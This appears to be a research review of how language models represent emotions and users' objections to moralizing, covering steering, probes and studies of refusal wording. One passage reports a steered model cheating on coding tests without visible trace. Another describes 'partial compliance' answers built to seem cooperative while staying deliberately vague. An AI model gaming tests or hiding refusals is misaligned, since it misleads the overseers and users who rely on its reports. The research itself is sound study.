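Claude's activations are not public, so other researchers have tried to reproduce the emotion vectors in open models. Hollowell generated 205,200 new stories with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran them through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which Google hadn't trained to act as an assistant. The valence line accounted for 26.7 percent of the variance and correlated with human ratings at 0.72. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, but only with all 171 emotions and in later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) also reports a dominant valence line in the newer Gemma 4 31B. These directions probably come from learning to predict text, since a base model has them, although Hollowell found Gemma's using stories in Claude's style.

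Hollowell also warns against reading the vectors token by token. For 53 percent of the emotions, the strongest response in a large collection of ordinary documents fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word. For 36 emotions, including "humiliated" and "outraged", it fell on the digit in a placeholder such as "NAME_1", which had replaced a person's name. These emotions all concern how people see or treat one another, so the model may gather such information at tokens that refer to a person. The placeholder itself may also cause the effect. The surrounding passages usually contained the emotion, so a vector is better at finding a passage that expresses annoyance than at showing which word caused it.

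Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the early experiments on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The intended emotion ranked highest for 9 of the 12 messages that imply an emotion, and the vectors again correlated with the model's preferences. Steering with emotions that went with preferred activities made the model rate activities lower, the opposite of the effect in Claude. Hong attributes this to Llama's safety training, which may make the model reject unsafe activities more strongly under positive steering.

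The effects were also tiny. Steering with "content" changed the ratings by −4.6 points, compared with +212 for "blissful" in Claude. Llama's ratings covered a range 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, but that explains little of the 46-fold difference. Hong steered a single layer, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues steered several, which may explain more of it. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier studies of small models also differed in extraction method and numerical precision, and that nobody had worked out how much of the variation between their results came from the models themselves.

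For this topic, the results about the two speakers are the most important to replicate, but neither Hollowell nor Hong tested them. Hollowell did try the twelve messages on Gemma, measuring at the end of the user's message, and the intended emotion ranked highest for none of them. After Hollowell corrected for each vector's average level, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 for all twelve, but Hollowell introduced the correction after seeing the failure and doesn't treat this as a finding.

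Another objection, made by Peiris (2026) in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, is that a model may primarily encode situations, such as an agent under pressure that is running out of options. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a vector computed from emotional stories would capture part of the situation's representation without itself driving behaviour. Peiris points to an experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude coding tests that it could pass only by cheating. Steering towards "desperate" made it cheat more often, yet its writing showed no sign of desperation. Steering away from "calm" also increased cheating, but made the writing visibly agitated. Sofroniew and colleagues instead interpret the first result as evidence that an emotion representation can influence behaviour without leaving traces in the text.

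Peiris also cites Anthropic's results for the later Claude Mythos Preview, in which activations on preferred tasks correlated with arousal (0.35 to 0.43) but not consistently with valence (−0.14 to 0.22). A negative emotion vector may therefore be an unreliable general measure of what a model disapproves of.

If Peiris is right, an "annoyed" vector that responds to the dinner user's complaint may be a faint copy of a more specific representation, such as "a person who asked for help is getting advice instead". That representation would be closer to disapproval of moralizing than any emotion is, because it includes what the person is annoyed about.

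### Why the vectors lack an object

An evaluation has an evaluator, an object and a verdict. The table compares what a reader understands from "I didn't want a sermon" with the closest representation in these studies.

| What the reader understands | Closest representation |
| --- | --- |
| Something is bad | Low valence |
| The user is irritated, not sad | "Annoyed", "irritated", "exasperated" |
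| She may look down on the assistant | "Contemptuous", "disdainful", "scornful" |
| She may turn on it | "Hostile", "angry" |
| The irritation is hers | Current-speaker vectors in her turn, other-party vectors in the reply |
| Someone else caused it | The direction for someone else's responsibility, in Llama 3.2 1B |
| She objects to the remark about honesty | None |
| She objects because it moralized | None |

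The last two rows are empty partly because of how researchers compute the vectors. The activation for a story about emotion e and topic t can be written as a sum:

h(e, t) = m + a(e) + b(t) + c(e, t)

Here m is the overall average, a(e) is what the emotion contributes whatever the topic, and b(t) is what the topic contributes whatever the emotion. c(e, t) is specific to that emotion about that topic, such as annoyance about a fence. By definition, a, b and c each average to zero. Since every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, averaging over the topics removes b and c, and subtracting the overall average m leaves only a(e).

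Suppose there were just two emotions and two topics, and a single number for each activation:

| | Fence | Harsh review | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annoyed | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Pleased | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The overall average is 4, so the vector for "annoyed" is 6 − 4 = 2. In the activations, annoyance about the fence is one unit higher than this predicts and annoyance about the review is one unit lower, but the averaging removes these differences from the vector. The researchers intended this, since they wanted a vector for annoyance in general. None of their 100 topics is about being lectured, but adding one wouldn't have helped, because the averaging would have removed whatever was specific to it.

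The steering results are consistent with this. The "hostile" vector lowered the ratings of whichever activities the researchers applied it to. In a separate test with somewhat weaker steering, the model described explaining science in simple terms, normally one of its favourite activities, as a way of exposing one's own ignorance. The vector added a negative attitude toward whatever the text at that position described.

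An emotion vector can therefore be active both during moralizing and during a complaint about it. Sofroniew and colleagues found the "angry" vector active while Claude considered a request to get more money out of young, low-income players of a game with gambling-like features, and while it listed the harms. They also found it active in some refusals. If the assistant then lectured the user and she angrily told it to stop, the same vector would probably be active during her message, even though her anger would be about the lecture rather than about exploiting people.

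Averaging removes the emotion's object from the vector, but the model still has information about it. While Claude reads a story about a man who is annoyed about a fence, its activations must contain information about the fence, or it couldn't continue the story sensibly. Hollowell notes that a single direction doesn't record which character an emotion belongs to or is aimed at, and that the model may hold such links in combinations of directions or in the stored information that attention draws on. A representation of disapproval of moralizing would have to link the user's irritation to what the assistant did to provoke it.

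## How to test for a representation of disapproval of moralizing

An emotion vector doesn't specify what the emotion is about, so a test for disapproval of moralizing has to vary the target of the disapproval. For example, researchers could have a listener make the same complaint about a moral remark and about a factual error, then check whether the model encodes the two complaints differently.

### Why an "impolite" vector isn't enough

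Researchers have computed directions for many character traits, so an obvious first step is to look for a direction or feature labelled "preachy", "sanctimonious" or "condescending". No published one appears to isolate the concept under any of these names, although the catalogues are large and many features have no label. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which maps the characters that three open models can play, acknowledges that its list of characters is probably incomplete.

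The nearest well-documented trait is "impolite". *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) reprints the instructions used to compute the trait's vector, which come from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 study by Runjin Chen and colleagues. A model answers the same questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to do the opposite, and the vector is the average difference in activations between the two sets of answers. The last column below is a judgement about ordinary lectures and does not come from the study.

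| Instruction for the trait | Opposite instruction | Does a typical lecture fit the trait? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Be blunt and skip the courtesies | Be polite and considerate | Sometimes |
| Be curt, as if the question annoyed you | Be patient and courteous | Rarely |
| Be dismissive of the user's feelings | Acknowledge the user's perspective | Sometimes |
| Assert superiority and condescend | Treat the user as an equal | Often |
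| Be abrupt and get to the point | Add greetings and closings | No |

Each pair of instructions goes with the same 20 questions, so each contributes a fifth of the resulting vector:

v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄ + v₅) / 5

Only v₄ concerns condescension. The instructions to be curt and abrupt would, if anything, remove a remark like "Honesty matters in families", because it is courteous and the answer is complete without it. Pushing a model towards "impolite" could therefore make it lecture less. The questions also give a model little reason to moralize, since they are about things like baking a cake, fixing a tap and the offside rule.

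A probe's accuracy wouldn't reveal this mixture. Razdan and Balamurugan trained probes to distinguish answers showing a trait from answers showing its opposite. Averaged over seven traits and three models, the probes' accuracy was 89 percent on new questions and 88 percent on new instructions. The five instructions for a trait therefore usually have a shared effect, but for "impolite" that effect could be hostility or just short answers.

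A researcher could compute v₄ by itself, but it would still represent an assistant talking down to a user rather than a listener's objection to it.

### Crossing the remark with the reaction

The choice of comparison matters more than how consistent the resulting direction looks. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi et al., 2026) compares two directions computed from questions with known answers. The first came from comparing a question followed by its correct answer with the question alone, and the second from comparing correct answers with wrong ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the first direction was much more consistent, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 versus 10. But using it to choose among possible answers to science questions gave the right one only 28 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the second, because it had captured the presence of an answer rather than its correctness.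 Similarly, comparing complaints about sermons with conversations that contain no complaint would mostly yield a direction for complaints in general.

A better design crosses what the assistant does with how the listener reacts. In the dinner conversation, the assistant writes the text message and adds one of two remarks, and the user gives one of two replies:

| The assistant adds | The user disapproves | The user approves |
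| --- | --- | --- |
| Moralizing: "Honesty matters in families." | "I could have done without that last line." | "I am very glad about that last line." |
| Factual error: "Colds last for months." | "I could have done without that last line." | "I am very glad about that last line." |

Both remarks are four words long, and the user asked for neither. Both replies are eight words long and end in "that last line", so a researcher can read the activations at the full stop after those words in all four versions. Any difference in activations there must come from the earlier text.

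The two rows don't match perfectly, because a user who is glad about the moral remark may agree with it, while a user who is glad about the error has presumably failed to notice it. A third row with a true but unrequested remark, such as "Ginger tea soothes throats", would help separate dislike of moralizing from dislike of unrequested advice.

The experiment could then run as follows:

1. Write all versions for about 100 topics, such as tipping, eating meat and returning a borrowed drill. Have people confirm that the moral remarks moralize and that the approving replies don't sound sarcastic.
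2. Set aside 20 topics, keeping all versions of a topic together.
3. Use the other 80 topics to choose a layer and train a probe that separates disapproved moralizing from everything else.
4. Project the texts on the 20 held-out topics onto the probe's direction, and average each kind of text.
5. Steer the model along the direction while it writes its own answers.

Some held-out topics should be very different from those used to learn the direction. Armstrong and colleagues found that, in two small models, the directions for correct answers to science questions, school biology questions and questions about common misconceptions were nearly at right angles to one another. The science direction worked on related school subjects but not on misconceptions. A direction learned from arguments about white lies might also fail on arguments about meat.

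### Reading the four averages

Suppose that the held-out texts give these average projections, which are invented:

| | Disapproved | Approved | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moralizing | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Factual error | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Disapproved moralizing has the highest projection, at 1.4, and the next highest is 0.9. A probe with a threshold midway between them, at 1.15, would pick out disapproved moralizing on average, and a researcher might conclude that the model represents disapproval of moralizing.

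But two general signals explain all four numbers. Start from 0.1, add 0.5 if the assistant moralizes and add 0.8 if the user disapproves. This gives 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.4 for disapproved moralizing, and it reproduces the other three values too. The useful quantity is the *interaction*, which measures whether disapproval raises the projection more for moralizing than for an error:

(1.4 − 0.6) − (0.9 − 0.1) = 0

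If the first value were 2.0 instead, the interaction would be (2.0 − 0.6) − (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.6. The two general signals together would still predict only 1.4, so the extra 0.6 would suggest something specific to the combination.

Whether 0.6 is large depends on how much the interaction varies between topics. If the standard deviation across topics is 1, the standard error with 20 held-out topics is 1/√20 ≈ 0.22, and 0.6 is about 2.7 standard errors from zero. With five topics, the standard error would be 0.45, and the same result could easily be due to chance.

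The probe might also miss a specific signal that lies along some other direction. A researcher can look for one directly by computing the interaction from the average activations themselves. Write M for moralizing, E for an error, D for disapproved and A for approved:

w = [mean(MD) − mean(MA)] − [mean(ED) − mean(EA)]

We can only tell whether w captures anything real by testing it on held-out topics. In the training texts, the interaction along w always equals the length of w, which is positive even when the activations are pure noise.

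A positive interaction on new topics has at least one explanation other than disapproval of moralizing. The model may represent people as more annoyed by sermons than by errors. A general annoyance signal would then contribute 1.4 in the moralizing row and 0.8 in the error row, which would also produce an interaction of 0.6. Researchers could check this by having people rate how annoyed each user seems and comparing texts with equal ratings. They could also include something that annoys people even more than a sermon, such as an insult.

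An interaction of zero would be informative, but it wouldn't settle whether the model represents disapproval of moralizing. The model might keep "somebody moralized" and "somebody disapproves" as separate signals and use attention to connect them. To test for this connection, researchers could write texts in which the assistant adds both the moral remark and the error, and the user objects only to "the first remark" or only to "the second remark". Every text then contains moralizing, an error and a complaint, so researchers can't use general signals for these to identify which remark the user dislikes. Half of the texts should reverse the order of the remarks, so that "first" doesn't always mean the moral one.

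### Controls

People who object to moralizing tend to use words like "sermon", "preach" and "lecture". *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how much of a probe's accuracy such textual cues can explain. A probe of the models' activations identified questions about events after the models' training cutoff with 98.2 percent accuracy, but simple features of the text reached 94.0 to 95.2 percent, because the year mentioned in a question is nearly enough to classify it.

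The crossed texts guard unusually well against a result that comes from the words alone. If a classifier gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, switching from approval to disapproval changes its score by the same amount in both rows, because the replies are the same. The interaction is therefore exactly zero. Natural complaints lack this protection, because complaints about moralizing use words, such as "sermon", that complaints about factual errors rarely do. A study that includes natural complaints should report how well a classifier does with the words alone.

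Moralizing makes answers longer, and judges' scores often rise with length. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) found correlations of up to 0.6 between word count and an LLM judge's scores for qualities such as depth of reasoning. Researchers should match the lengths of the texts and also count the words in any answers the model later writes.

To distinguish disapproval from rudeness, researchers can test the direction on a courteous complaint ("Thank you, but I'd rather have only the text") and on rude approval ("About time somebody told me, you coward"). If the direction responds only to the rude approval, it represents rudeness.

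One test is to compare complaints the user endorses with complaints she only quotes. She endorses the complaint in "My brother would call that a sermon, and he's right" but rejects it in "My brother would call that a sermon, but I liked it". A representation of the *user's* disapproval should be much more active on the first sentence. If it is equally active on both, it may represent the brother's disapproval, or only the word "sermon". Another good test is a request to translate "Stop preaching" into French, since nobody in the conversation need disapprove of anything.

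**Shuffled labels.** Researchers who try many layers and directions will find some that look impressive by chance. To measure this effect, they can randomly swap the labels "moralizing" and "error" for about half of the topics, repeat the entire search and record the largest interaction. The repeated search has to include the choice of layer, or the test will be too easy to pass. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, ran a check of this kind with 200 random regroupings of their texts, each time recording the largest difference among all features. If the true labels give a stronger result than all 200 shuffles, the chance of a result that strong without a real effect is about 1 in 201.

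### What a probe adds to the model's own answer

A much easier test is to ask the model, "Is the user objecting to being moralized at?" A probe is more interesting if it recovers information that isn't in the model's answer, and results from recent studies differ on how often that happens.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) found that probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified which capabilities a query would require, along three axes, much more accurately than the model itself did. The probes got all three axes right for 94 percent of queries, while the model, after seeing four examples, got them right for 68 percent. Only the probes were right for 30 percent of queries, and only the model was right for 4 percent.

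Armstrong and colleagues reported a similar result for correct answers. Across five models, selecting answers by their projections onto the researchers' direction was more accurate than selecting them by the models' own probabilities. The improvement was up to 32 percentage points on factual tests and 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

A probe's advantage tends to shrink when it is compared with better baselines. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write out their answers, ten simple features of the visible text predict correctness at least as well as probes do. The paper also describes a task that rules out such shortcuts. An ant moves around a grid, and the model sees a proposed final position that nobody could judge right or wrong without following the moves. A classifier that saw only the proposed position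 scored 0.500, which is chance. On short paths, the model's own output scored 0.59 and the probe scored 0.70, so the probe recovered some information that the output didn't. On paths too long for the model to follow, the output scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58.

The equivalent check here is a classifier that is given only the user's reply. On the crossed texts, it should do no better than chance at predicting whether the assistant moralized or made an error. If it does better, the replies contain information about which one happened.

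Another baseline uses other models' results. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested whether probes could predict when a model would fail a question. The probes scored 0.58 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, but predictions based on the average failure rate of five other models on the same question scored 0.86 to 0.93. The probes mostly detected how hard the question was for any model.

A probe for disapproval could similarly learn that people often resent remarks about diet and seldom resent remarks about drink-driving, which any model trained on similar text would encode. This is fine if the aim is to find attributed disapproval, which is about other people's reactions. But a researcher who wants to claim that the probe has found the model's own evaluation of moralizing needs steering experiments.

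### Steering and its side effects

For the steering test, the researcher gives the assistant requests that invite moral comment, subtracts w while it writes, and counts the words, moral remarks and other unrequested remarks in each answer. The researcher also needs to run the same requests with no steering, with a general direction for disapproval, and with random directions of the same length as w.

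| What happens when the researcher subtracts w | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| More moral remarks, with little else changed | The model uses a specific evaluation of moralizing |
| More unrequested remarks of every kind | The direction discourages additions in general |
| The same change as with general disapproval | The direction isn't specific to moralizing |
| The same change as with random directions | Steering has disturbed the model |
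| No change | Trained avoidance, or a direction that the model doesn't use |

The result in the last row may be common, because many steering vectors work poorly. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested vectors on 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits in Llama 2 7B Chat, and found that two properties of the training examples predict success: how well the two classes of examples separate along the vector, and how closely the differences between paired examples align with the average difference.

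Suppose the differences for two topics are (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their average is (3.5, 3.5), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with it. If the differences are instead (3, 4) and (3, −4), the average is (3, 0) and each cosine similarity is only 0.6. Steering along (3, 0) then leaves out most of the change in either topic. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

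A researcher can calculate this agreement for w before steering. It will probably be lower than for a simple trait, because w combines four averages instead of two. If the errors in these averages are independent and similar in size, the noise is about 1.4 times as large. Low agreement could also mean that the model represents resentment of a remark about lying and resentment of a remark about meat in largely different ways.

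When steering does work, it also changes other qualities of the text. Adarsh and colleagues steered three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters towards or away from 11 behaviours, such as seeking wealth or preferring immediate rewards. They scored the text on 15 qualities, including formality, emotional tone, evaluative language and use of evidence. Of 495 comparisons, 424 showed a statistically significant change. Steered text was usually more ambiguous and contradictory, while evaluative language increased in some cases and decreased in others. Perplexity, a common measure of how unexpected a text is to a model, correlated with these qualities at 0.38 at most, so relying on perplexity would miss much of the change.

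This is a problem for a study of moralizing because people recognize a lecture partly by its formality and evaluative language. An assistant could seem less preachy after steering only because it had become more casual. As a partial remedy, Adarsh and colleagues added a second vector that pushes the affected quality back, and tested it on six of the qualities. It restored the original score in 78 percent of cases, and about 93 percent of the samples kept the intended effect of steering. For evaluative language, the success rate was 93 percent. The result would be more convincing if steering along w still changed the number of moral remarks after such a correction.

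Researchers should test a range of steering strengths in both directions, because amplifying a feature that responds to complaints about preaching might produce something unrelated. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a feature in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that was most active in text where an AI explains that it is only an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5 percent of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature didn't make them more frequent. At a medium strength, the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent, and at a higher strength the disclaimers disappeared.

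Comparing a feature with random directions shows how much of its effect comes merely from disturbing the model's activations. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related features together, 7 of 72 answers turned into sentences filled with placeholder text. Random directions that distorted the activations by the same amount did this in only 6 of 2,400 answers, but they also reduced the variety of the vocabulary by about a third. The usual checks for repetition and length can miss such damage.

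Finally, someone has to judge whether the steered answers moralize. Razdan and Balamurugan had Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro score the same answers for traits such as sycophancy, and the two judges' scores correlated at 0.89. Yet when the researchers compared two versions of an intervention on one small model, Gemini scored the full version 18 points more sycophantic and DeepSeek scored it 10 points less. That comparison used only five pairs of answers, but it shows that judges can agree about most answers and still disagree about an intervention's effect. Human raters should score at least a sample of the answers without knowing which ones came from a steered model.

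### Teaching the model a new word

Unlike probes and steering vectors, which come from outside the model's language, the method in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) adds a new word to the model's vocabulary. The word starts with the embedding (the list of numbers a model assigns to a token before any layer processes it) of an unrelated neutral word. The researchers put the new word into prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer", and pair each prompt with a preferred answer that shows a concept and a rejected one that doesn't. Training changes only the new word's embedding.

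The researchers tried this on Gemma 3 4B with 700 questions per concept, then asked the model what each new word meant. To check each explanation, they put it in place of the new word and measured whether it changed the model's answers in the same way. The table shows how much of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples each method closed.

| Concept | New word | Model's long description | First synonym it gave |
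| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |

For flattery, ordinary answers scored 1.6 out of 10 and the training examples 8.5, so 103 percent corresponds to a score of about 8.7.

The replacement test is necessary because how plausible an explanation sounds doesn't show whether it is accurate. Gemma offered "lack" as one synonym for a new word trained to produce single-sentence answers. Although "lack" sounds wrong, asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word.

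Nobody appears to have tried this with disapproval of moralizing, but the crossed texts would suit it. The prompt would contain the dinner conversation up to the assistant's remark, followed by a request for "a ___ reply" from the user. After a moral remark, the preferred reply would object and the rejected one would approve, and after a factual error it would be the reverse. Without the factual-error examples, the word in the blank could come to mean only "annoyed".

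The researcher would then test the word on new topics and ask the model to explain it. If "irritable" had the same effect as the word, including after errors, the training would have failed to teach the specific concept. If only a description such as "resents being told how to behave" had that effect, the model would have linked the word to something close to disapproval of moralizing.

Success would show that a single input can make the model express the concept, but not that the concept affects ordinary answers, since training may find an input unlike any normal text. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that some of their new embeddings became unusually large, and experimented with a penalty to keep them near a normal size. A researcher could then compare w with the activations that the new word produces. If they pointed in similar directions on held-out topics, two quite different methods would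 have found the same thing.

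## How refusals judge users, and how users respond

When an assistant refuses a request, the decision determines whether the user gets what she asked for. The wording determines whether she also hears that she shouldn't have asked. A user can accept the decision and still object to the wording. Suppose the dinner assistant had declined to write the false excuse. It could have done so in several ways, all of which leave the user without a text message:

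| Refusal | Reason it gives | What the words evaluate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "I can't write that." | None | Nothing |
| "I can't send texts from your phone." | Lack of ability | The assistant's abilities |
| "My guidelines don't allow me to write that." | A company's rules | Nothing openly, though the rule hints at a judgement |
| "I won't write that, because it would deceive your sister." | An ethical objection | The lie |
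| "I won't write that. It would be kinder to tell her the truth." | An implied ethical objection | The lie, by way of advice |

Only the last two of the five replies moralize. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) cites a 2024 paper in which Andy Arditi and colleagues linked refusal in language models to a single direction in their activations. Since all five replies refuse, a direction that represents only refusal wouldn't distinguish the two that moralize from the other three.

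### Apologies followed by moral advice

Zappavigna (2025), in *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, applied the appraisal framework to chatbots' refusals of "unsafe" requests. The refusals tended to open with an apology, followed by judgements of propriety, meaning whether behaviour is ethical. They included advice about what was "important" and "not appropriate". Zappavigna calls this a prosody, because the evaluation spreads through the text rather than being confined to one word, and finds that it raises the stakes of the exchange despite the apology.

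A refusal of the dinner request in this style might read: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. It's important to be honest with family, and deceiving her wouldn't be appropriate." Although the apology protects the user's face, the rest of the refusal threatens it. "Important" is literally an appreciation of honesty, like "Honesty matters in families", while "wouldn't be appropriate" is a judgment of what the user plans to do. Both evaluations are bare assertions, which leave the user little room to disagree.

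### What 16 models wrote to 200 harmful requests

In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026), Ruoxuan Li, Pinqiao Wang and colleagues measured how common such judgements are. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 12 models, four of which they tested both with and without a reasoning mode. This gave 16 configurations and 3,200 responses. The prompts covered 14 categories of harm, from violent crime to copyright, with 132 taken from a safety benchmark and 68 from a collection of real conversations.

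Two of the researchers coded 100 responses by hand, and GPT-5.5 then coded all 3,200 using the same manual. The coding has three layers:

1. The action: whether the model did all, part or none of what the user requested.
2. The reason for a refusal: ethics, policy, lack of ability or none.
3. The wording: whether the refusal is explicit, and whether it contains features such as an apology, empathy or an alternative.

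Two features in the third layer matter most here. A "negative stance" presents the request, or the intention behind it, as wrong. A "normative suggestion" proposes a different action as better or more proper, as in "It would be kinder to tell her the truth".

The models complied at least partly with 21 percent of the requests and refused 77 percent in their own words. A provider's safety filter blocked most of the rest. Of the refusals, 70 percent gave an ethical reason, 23 percent gave no reason, 6 percent cited policy and 1 percent cited a lack of ability. Li and colleagues interpret these reasons as ways of assigning responsibility, either to the company's rules when a model cites its guidelines or to the request when it gives an ethical reason.

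None of the 16 models hedged when refusing, and only about 3 percent of refusals began with an explanation. But 55 percent offered help with something else, and 39 percent supplied a substitute, an approach related to what OpenAI calls safe completion.

The table shows nine of the models, all without a reasoning mode. The last three columns are percentages of each model's refusals.

| Model | Requests refused | Ethical reason | Negative stance | Apology |
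| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 8% | 4% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 55% | 40% |
| GPT-5.3 | 88% | 87% | 61% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 85% | 89% | 88% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80% | 89% | 78% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 75% | 91% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 71% | 77% | 78% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 21% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 75% | 72% | 61% |

How often a model refuses is a poor predictor of how often it judges. Llama 3.1 8B refused the most requests but rarely took a negative stance, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro refused the fewest and almost always took one. Gemini also offered a substitute most often, in 67 percent of its refusals. A refusal can therefore be both judgmental and helpful, which may be one reason LLM judges have preferred some refusals that scold.

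GPT-4o avoided judging users mainly by repeating a stock refusal. It gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals, and 72 percent of those were the same sentence, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." This is consistent with trained avoidance, since a fixed sentence leaves no room for a moral remark.

Reasoning mode changed the rate of a typical feature by only 2 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the study with 13 of the models and a partly new set of 262 prompts, feature rates differed from the original ones by only about 3 points on average.

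### The decline of the apology

OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90 percent of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate had fallen to between 0 and 4 percent. OpenAI's models became more judgemental over the same period, with negative stance rising from 4 percent in GPT-4o to 61 percent in GPT-5.3, a model that OpenAI had tried to make less preachy. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was already strongly evaluative in 2024. Both companies' newest models still make moral judgements when they refuse, but they rarely begin with the contrite opening that Zappavigna described.

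Li and colleagues ask whether the companies intended this or whether it is a side effect of other training. They suspect it makes refusals sound superior. But a chatbot's apology may not be worth much. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz argue that chatbots echo the form of human apologies and may not be the kind of agents that can apologize at all. GPT-4o's apologies were mostly part of a stock phrase, which supports their argument. Even so, an empty apology can soften a refusal, as "I'm afraid we're full" does on a restaurant's booking system.

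### Judgement where it may do harm

The models adapted their wording to the type of request. Refusals about suicide and self-harm contained the most empathy and apologies, but about 40 percent of them took a negative stance, compared with about 62 percent of all refusals (calculated from the rates for each model). Li and colleagues consider this a serious problem, because people who think about harming themselves often already feel ashamed, and British clinical guidance asks professionals to be non-judgemental. A model can refuse to describe methods of self-harm without calling the wish to know about them wrong.

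Empathy can also carry a judgement. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional about any thoughts of harming others. This is coded as empathy because it expresses concern for the user, but it also suggests that the user may be mentally ill. Li and colleagues regard that as a judgement that could provoke people as much as open criticism. Measuring only negative stance would therefore miss some of the ways refusals judge people.

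### How much of this is moralizing

The 70 percent figure covers more than moralizing. An "ethical" reason can be that an act is illegal or physically dangerous, and a "negative stance" can be a plain statement that an act is illegal or harmful. In one coded example, a user wanted to bypass the thermal protection of a commercial coffee roaster, and the model advised against it because of the risk of overheating and fire. The researchers coded this as an ethical refusal with a negative stance, although most people would call it a safety warning. "That would be fraud" and "You should be ashamed of asking" could also receive this code.

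"Normative suggestion" comes closer to lecturing, but models and people agreed least about this feature. The two human coders agreed on every case. GPT-5.5's agreement with them, measured by kappa, was only 0.59, and Claude Opus 4.8's was 0.24. Claude found 6 of the 20 suggestions the humans identified and labelled the other 14 only as alternatives. The human coders also wrote the study, so their perfect agreement may reflect an understanding that other readers wouldn't share. GPT-5.5's coding implies that about 36 percent of all refusals contained such a suggestion, but this number is less reliable than the others.

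Every prompt in the study was harmful, so the results can't show how often assistants moralize about white lies or eating steak. The researchers inferred from theories of politeness that judgemental refusals threaten users' face, or social self-image. They didn't measure users' reactions, so other evidence is needed to test whether users mind.

### How people rate refusals

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) reports two early experiments on how users respond to denials, one about technical limits and one about policy restrictions. The experiments compared brief denials with factual, diverting and opinionated ones. Participants found the brief, unexplained denials more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant, and they generally appreciated denials that diverted them to something else.

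Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, examined whether users' motives affect how they judge refusals. Each of 480 participants rated eight responses while playing a user with an innocent or malicious motive. Direct refusals received the worst ratings, and refusals with an explanation did somewhat better. The best-rated alternative to full compliance was "partial compliance", which gives general information without usable details and never mentions a refusal. It hurt perceptions less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Participants may have preferred it partly because it hides the refusal, since the researchers designed these answers to seem cooperative while being deliberately vague.

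In Pasch's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes, users also favoured fuller refusals. Ethical refusals that were longer by one standard deviation won 9 percentage points more of their comparisons, and those closer in meaning to the user's prompt won 1.6 points more. But a longer refusal might contain a reason, an alternative or a moral lecture, and the analysis doesn't distinguish between them.

Explanations also have limits. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 answers to general-knowledge questions. The system refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group. Some groups saw only that the system was unable to answer, while others also read that it had found too little information or conflicting information. The table gives average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale from 1 to 5.

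| Refusals among 18 answers | Without explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

The explanation helped when refusals were rare, but when refusals were twice as frequent, the improvement was small and not statistically significant. Participants also preferred false answers to refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an assistant should have refused.

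People with a strong need for definite answers rated a system 0.41 points higher if it never refused, but refusals hardly affected other people's overall opinion of the system. The refusals in this experiment were admissions of ignorance, without moral judgement. If the same moral reason were repeated, it might similarly lose its effect, or it might annoy people more each time. Neither Nahar and colleagues nor Zheng and colleagues compared the same refusal with and without a moral judgement.

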